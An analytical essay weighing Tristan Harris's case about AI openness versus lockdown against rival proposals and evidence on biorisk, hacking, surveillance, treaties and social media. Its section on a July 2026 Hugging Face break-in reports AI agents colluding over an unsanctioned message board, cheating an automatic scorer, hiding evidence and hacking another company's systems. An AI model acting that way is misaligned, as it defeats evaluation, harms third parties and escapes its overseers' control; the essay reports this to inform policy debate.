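*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, Semafor reported. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 defence of the plan, says chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have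 to register and accept inspections. Eventually, either country could halt the chips remotely.

Howard had argued that controls on training would fail because volunteers could pool their gaming computers. According to the blog, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret. That may change, and the plan allows for taxing or redesigning consumer chips if their production grows too much.

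Plan A also tries to stop regulators and the leading companies from keeping AI to themselves. It would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download, after 2030. But developers would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with the same computing power could build something comparable. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. The blog's author worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the publishing rule. Harris should share that worry, because the ban alone would be the kind of lockdown he warns against.

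### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if research moves fast, because organisations and laws change slowly. They don't expect it to bring sudden catastrophe or utopia. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

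"AI as Normal Technology" argues for preparing society to absorb harm, which it calls resilience, and opposes most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. In phishing, for example, a fraudster sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse doesn't work well. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, and they also stop fraudsters who don't use AI. Limiting access can take good tools away from defenders and leave everyone exposed if somebody steals the model.

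Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition will make countries careless. They think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons, because an AI accident mostly hurts the country where it happens. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no similar reason to race towards unsafe power stations. This is a fair challenge to Harris, but it leaves out much of what worries him, because Narayanan and Kapoor set aside military AI and focus on the use of AI, whereas the race Harris describes is to build AGI.

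Slow adoption also does more to protect jobs than to prevent attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, where they write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They don't expect a smooth transition by default, and they say that schools, hospitals and power grids lack good defences. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. Resilience is therefore a bit like the narrow path, because both require deliberate effort.

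Their case against restriction is harder for Harris to answer. They say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to the best models would delay others by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps researchers' freedom to move abroad. They ask people who favour restrictions to say where they would stop, and Harris hasn't given a general answer. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

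### If nobody can control it

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares differ from Harris on how much it matters who builds superhuman AI. If nobody can control such a system, it matters little whether a democracy, a dictator or a careful company builds it.

Yudkowsky made a shorter version of the case at TED two years before Harris's talk. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he argues that people shouldn't expect their first critical attempt at controlling a dangerous AI to go well, because that AI will differ in important ways from the weaker systems they practised on. He can't say exactly how humanity would lose to it, just as he can't predict a top chess program's moves but still knows the program would beat him.

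Harris acknowledges that his two axes assume controllable AI, and so concedes that who holds the power becomes secondary if control fails. But who holds it still matters before then, because ten developers are easier to stop than ten thousand. Someone who fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view would therefore have a strong reason to prefer at least a temporary lockdown, and would reject Harris's equal treatment of the two axes.

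There is also a tension within Harris's own case. He needs AI to be controllable for the two axes to matter, but his argument for ending the race is that the winner couldn't control its prize. The two fit together only if he is unsure about control. Take the earlier example, in which a developer gets 5 by racing alone and 4 if both developers hold back. Let $q$ be the probability that the winner can't control what it builds and gets 0. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint when

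$$5(1-q) < 4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.2$$

If the probability $q$ that no one could control the system is 0.3, two developers who trust each other should hold back. But there is still a 70% chance that someone could control it, and then it matters a great deal who does. Harris can therefore argue both for restraint and for caring about who holds power, but not while claiming to be certain about whether AI can be controlled. He told his TED audience that AI "cannot be reliably controlled", which sounds more certain than his two axes allow.

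### Distraction and panic

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece for The Intercept, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She argued that talk of extinction gave executives a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm their products already do. Her criticism is aimed at the executives, but it also applies to anyone who makes catastrophe the main subject.

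Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had raised a related objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), arguing that the history of technology shows the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Harris can accept most of that, since it is half of his framing. He also works on present harms, including chatbots that endanger teenagers. On The Great Simplification in March 2026, he discussed misuse, economic harm, concentrated power and surveillance together, and said that people who feel overwhelmed by the risks tend to shut down. Lennard may be right about the executives' motives, but those motives don't determine whether their warnings are true.

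The Daily Beast's complaint is almost the opposite of hers, that Harris exaggerates harm and did the same with social media. Its best evidence is how Harris used the statistic that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The figure came from a single survey question, answered by about 150 of the 4,271 experts contacted. When the journalist Kara Swisher pointed this out, Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later he co-wrote a New York Times article that relied on the same figure.

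That is a fair criticism of how he uses evidence. The article also argues that too much caution can do harm, for example by blocking nuclear power and so increasing carbon emissions. Earlier panics can't show that AI is safe, so this doesn't refute the TED argument, but it is a reason to be careful with Harris's claim that the outcomes he describes are "probable", which he supports mainly with one precedent, social media. That precedent is less clear than he suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that research into the harms of social media is still inconclusive, partly because it is hard to trace a particular harm to the product.

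### Are there only two options?

Harris doesn't quite say that chaos and dystopia are the only outcomes, although his framing can look like a false choice between them. In the talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called chaos "one of the probable outcomes" of decentralising AI, but in the published text this became "the probable outcome". Both versions also discuss loss of control.

AI's power has several parts that can go to different people, but Harris treats it as a single thing that a society either spreads or concentrates. Plan A centralises control over chips and spreads the research. Buterin would spread defensive technology and let international bodies switch off the largest machines. Alex Komoroske, in the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, answers Altman by separating models from personal data. He accepts that a few companies may end up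 running the models, but wants users to keep their histories where no company can read them and take them along when they switch provider.

In 2026 Howard suggested another split, which Willison (2026) quotes. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, though he didn't want to slow AI's self-improvement. It might not work, since a rival could use the model to overtake the leader. The proposal is hard to place on either axis because it restricts the most powerful company and gives everyone else more access.

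Some choices don't fit the axes. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists among its strategies both restricting chip exports to slow China down and lifting the restrictions to keep China dependent on American chips. Both aim to keep power in American hands, but only the first restricts access.

### Is the middle any safer?

The image of a path between two dangers makes a moderate policy look safe, but showing that both extremes are bad doesn't establish that a moderate policy is safe. Harris doesn't claim that the path is best because it lies in the middle, since he defines it by responsibility.

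Let $x$ be how open AI is, from 0 (fully locked down) to 1 (fully open). If misuse causes $x^2$ of harm and concentrated power causes $(1-x)^2$, total harm is 1 at either extreme and $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ in the middle, so the middle is the best choice. If the harms are instead $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{1-x}$, total harm is still 1 at the extremes but $0.71 + 0.71 \approx 1.41$ in the middle, which makes the middle the worst choice.

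The two cases differ in how early the harm arrives. In the second case, a little openness already brings most of the misuse, and a little central control already brings most of the abuse of power. Bostrom's black ball is an example on the misuse side, because a technology that any of 8,000 people could use to destroy a city is very dangerous well before everyone has it. Harris would have to argue that AI is more like the first case, which he doesn't do in the TED talk. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of compromise. They think restricting access could help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the dangers of an ordinary technology, and that the reverse is true of open release.

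### One decision: releasing a strong open model

"Power matched with responsibility" is hard to disagree with, so it may not rule out much. Suppose a company has trained a strong model and has to decide whether to publish its weights.

The principle does settle some things. The company can't publish the model without testing it, hide known dangers, or disclaim all blame in the licence. If it keeps the model to itself, it still has power and must answer to somebody for how it uses that power. CHT adds that the burden of proof is on the builder.

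But once a company publishes a model, it can no longer correct its mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Nobody can withdraw and fix copies that people have already downloaded. Howard and Harris seem to disagree about whether the company is still responsible for the harm those copies cause. Howard thinks the law should punish the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, not its maker. Harris proposes product liability for open-source AI, which suggests that the maker stays responsible, but he doesn't say whether some models are too dangerous to publish at all.

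Liability might not settle whether to publish either. Suppose publishing would earn a company $1 billion and bring the public $15 billion in benefits, but carries a small chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the company is worth $10 billion, it could pay for at most a thousandth of the damage.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm | Company's expected bill | Its bill if it could pay in full |
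|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | +$5 billion | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 500 | $20 billion | −$5 billion | $20 million | $20 billion |

Publishing benefits the public in the first row and harms it in the second, but the company publishes in both because its expected bill is tiny compared with the $1 billion it earns. If it somehow had to pay in full, it would publish in neither. Whether or not it pays in full, the company is legally responsible and gets one of the two decisions wrong.

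The competing views give more definite advice than Harris's principle, which is compatible with any of their answers. Howard would lean towards publishing, Plan A would forbid training such a model after 2030, and Yudkowsky and Soares would stop companies from building anything that approached superhuman ability. Kapoor and Narayanan would ask how much the release adds to what attackers can already get. If a rival will publish an equally strong model in four months, keeping this one back delays attackers' access by four months. CHT's roadmap narrows Harris's principle by calling for safety standards and outside audits, but somebody still has to decide which test result should stop a release.

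A stricter version of the principle would let companies publish only models whose worst plausible misuse they could pay for or undo. Harris might not accept this version, because it would block the release in both rows of the table, including the one where the public stood to gain $5 billion.

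## What the evidence says on the disputed points

### Amateurs in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test so far of Harris's fear about the biological risks of wide access to AI. This randomised trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

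The chatbots did help with some steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

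The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so the results are weak evidence on whether a novice could complete the whole project alone. And Bostrom worries less about the average novice than about a rare, determined person who might have a biology degree.

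This is modest evidence against Harris, and for the view that access alone changes little, but only for mid-2025 models. Models have improved a great deal since then. A repeat of the study with current models would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and it should include some trained biologists.

### Hackers, defenders and the open-weight gap

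The evidence on hacking is less systematic. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Both cases fit Harris's fear that AI lets a few people do much more damage.

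But Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts once it noticed them. Anthropic also sees only attacks that use its own systems, so its reports don't show how many criminals use open models or how many of these attacks would have happened anyway.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Bullock and colleagues mention an AI agent that found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These results give some support to Howard's argument about many defenders, but a fix protects people only after they install it.

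How long restrictions could hold attackers back depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, after estimating about a year in 2024. Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But his figure compares countries, and the best Chinese model may not be open. Epoch's estimate covers only released models, so it leaves out any further lead companies have in unreleased ones.

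On any of these figures, models as strong as those in the biology trial are probably free to download by now. The dates of open releases would also allow a better test than anecdotes. Researchers could count successful break-ins in the months before and after each major release, and compare them with how quickly defenders patched their systems. A lasting rise after each release would give Harris's "probable" some support, while a brief rise that ended once the patches went out would favor Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor.

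### Who keeps the strongest models

Some of the firmest evidence that AI strengthens oppressive states comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. They also found that weather that usually brings protesters out led to less unrest in places that had bought more. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) described Chinese work on language models for monitoring minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, and the use of AI by police, courts and prisons.

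China was authoritarian before it had any of this technology, so these studies can't show that centralising AI turns a free country into an unfree one. In the corridor model, the effect of such a shock depends on how strong society already is. Better detection doesn't automatically give officials control. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a tax department whose software correctly identified fake firms, but officials followed up late and inconsistently because they had no clear process for acting on the results.

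It would be more informative to compare democracies that buy similar systems but differ in the strength of their courts and press. If protest and investigative reporting declined after the purchases even where courts and the press were strong, the dystopia Harris warns of would be much more plausible.

Among companies, the concentration may already have begun. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that both hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these safely. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

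The advantage is already considerable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. If the companies keep such models to themselves, the result will look much like "lock it down", even though no government ordered it. The companies would be acting out of fear of losing control, whereas in Harris's TED talk society locks AI down to stop misuse.

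Mills's sources are anonymous, and alarmed employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The sources fear what executives will do, but they describe no abuse of power that has already happened. Anthropic replied to Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", while OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

It would help to know what the companies do with the models they hold back. Every few months, they could tell an outside body how far their best internal model is ahead of the public one and what they use it for. A growing gap would worry Harris less if they used the model for security research than for lobbying or entering new markets.

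### The break-in at Hugging Face

One example of Anthropic's point about internal models is from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

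Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging from their written reasoning, their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an internal model, and about 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

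This danger arose inside a leading company and was not caused by open release. A rule restricting the strongest models to a few trusted developers would still have let OpenAI run the same test. The incident is therefore evidence against lockdown as a complete answer, and against the assumption that whoever holds AI also controls it.

The incident fits Harris's picture of "deceptive, power-seeking, and unstable" geniuses less neatly. The agents cheated and tried to hide the evidence from the scorer, but the investigators found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They broke into another company's systems for a test score. That is alarming because it required no grand ambition, but it isn't evidence of a general drive for power.

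The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, 7–13 July. They agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or how far the agents had compromised its security. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. Because the transcripts came from an incident, they can't be used to estimate how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. In the earlier example, restraint was the better choice once developers put the chance of failed control above 20%. One break-in is a reason to raise that estimate, but it isn't enough to determine what the estimate should be.

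A fuller investigation could provide more evidence. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent researchers should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. OpenAI could also retrain the agents, and outsiders could then repeat the test without giving the agents any sign that they were being watched. If the cheating did not recur over many such tests, that would support Hammond's view that developers can solve the problem, whereas if it kept returning in new forms, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

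### Three precedents

Harris's three precedents all achieved something, but under conditions that AI may not share.

| | Test ban, 1963 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain | A few dozen countries at first, later all of them | Scientists and national regulators |
| Checks on compliance | Each side's own sensors, with no inspectors | National reports, trade limits, air measurements | Ethics committees and national law |
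| Available substitute | Underground tests | Other refrigerants and propellants | Screening embryos for inherited disease |
| Left undone | Underground tests, French and Chinese tests, the arms race | Illegal production, replacement gases that warm the climate | Embryo research, the gene-edited babies of 2018 |

Harris says that with the nuclear test ban, people built "infrastructure for mutual monitoring and enforcement", but the 1963 treaty had no such system. Washington wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The monitoring network came with a 1996 treaty banning all tests, which has never entered into force.

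The superpowers gave up only the nuclear tests they could verify, and an AI agreement might be similarly limited. Big training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, which inspectors could plausibly count, as Plan A proposes. Research on better methods, or a company's use of its own models to design the next one, is harder to verify, as underground tests were.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three and probably the least like AI. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits before the treaty and could sell replacements. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and a fund helped poorer members switch. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced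 much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No instrument can detect a secret AI project from across an ocean. It's also unclear what could substitute for AGI. Narrower AI systems might earn companies most of the money with less of the danger, but Harris himself argues that no other prize compares with AGI.

Harris overstates the case when he says that the United States and China coordinated to prevent germline editing, which means changing DNA in a way that children inherit. Their scientific academies and Britain's held a summit in 2015, and its organisers called clinical use irresponsible until questions of safety and social consent were settled. But the two governments never signed a treaty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child was born before a Chinese court sentenced him to three years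 in prison.

The norm has a fairly good record, since most scientists complied and a court punished He Jiankui, who didn't. But neither country gave up a military or commercial lead, and He Jiankui's violation harmed a few families. If Harris is right about uncontrollable AI, one violator could harm everyone.

The three cases support Harris's narrower claim that races aren't inevitable. They give little support to the idea that clarity about the harm ends races, because in each case the parties also had a substitute, and under the two treaties they could check each other's compliance. A practical trial would be more useful than a fourth precedent. One government could hide a large training run while a friendly government tries to find it. If the searchers usually succeeded, the test ban would be a much better precedent for an AI agreement than it is now.

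### Young people and social media

Harris's main precedent for AI is social media, which he blames for "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime". In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of high-school students who reported persistent feelings of sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 40% in 2023. The dispute is over how much of that increase social media caused.

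Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This is a correlation, and it combines social media with other screen use. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, came closer to an experiment by using the fact that Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which would move an average student only about three places in a line of 100.

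In the largest experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 adults to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small, and the experiment did not include minors. A teenager who quits while all her friends stay may gain much less than she would if they all left together, so experiments in which people quit individually could miss the most important harm.

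Harris specifically blames the business model for social media's harms. Guess and colleagues (2023) tested part of this claim by showing people the newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram, instead of the usual ranked feeds, for three months around the same election. People spent much less time on the platforms, as Harris would predict, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change.

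Harris was right that engagement-based design holds people's attention, and he may be right about mental health, but calling the result a "totally preventable societal catastrophe" goes beyond what researchers have established. Australia, which has required the big platforms to keep out children under 16 since December 2025, could provide better evidence. If teenagers' mental health there improved relative to similar countries, and improved most among the heaviest former users, social media would be a much stronger precedent for his argument about AI.

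### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two of the leading companies came closer than before to jointly rejecting the race, as Harris wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The laws would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, until January, and promised an experimental 14-day waiting period.

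The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), who quotes both principles in a commentary of the same title, thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

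OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the next two words in a text, its perplexity on them is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below for now.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures on the measure and offered to work on shared ones. But he pointed out that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ a lot in what they can do. He argued that a limit would be easy to game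 and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

This exchange provides a small part of the common knowledge Harris asked for, since rivals rarely share such data and each now knows what the other has said in public. The White House has also taken steps, which Amodei welcomed, towards an incident hotline with China, similar to the "red line phone" Harris wanted in April.

The actual restraint is slight. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. If the company kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI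 research would come about two weeks later. A 60–90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would delay it by about two months.

These results come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and no AI takeoff has happened to check them against. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from what each measure allows to continue. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

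Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would pause now and try to negotiate a deal. Harris is closer to Lifland on this point.

Harris had said that Anthropic would lose investors if it held back, but ABC News reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the Monday it announced the delay. This is weak evidence against his account of the race, because it covers a single day's trading less than two weeks after the company went public, and investors may have judged the delay too small to matter.

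Neither company has yet made its restraint depend on the other's, so the two announcements don't amount to an agreement. January will be a first test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. The evidence would be stronger if a company stopped at a shared limit despite a real loss to itself, and evaluators inside its rivals confirmed that those companies had stopped too.
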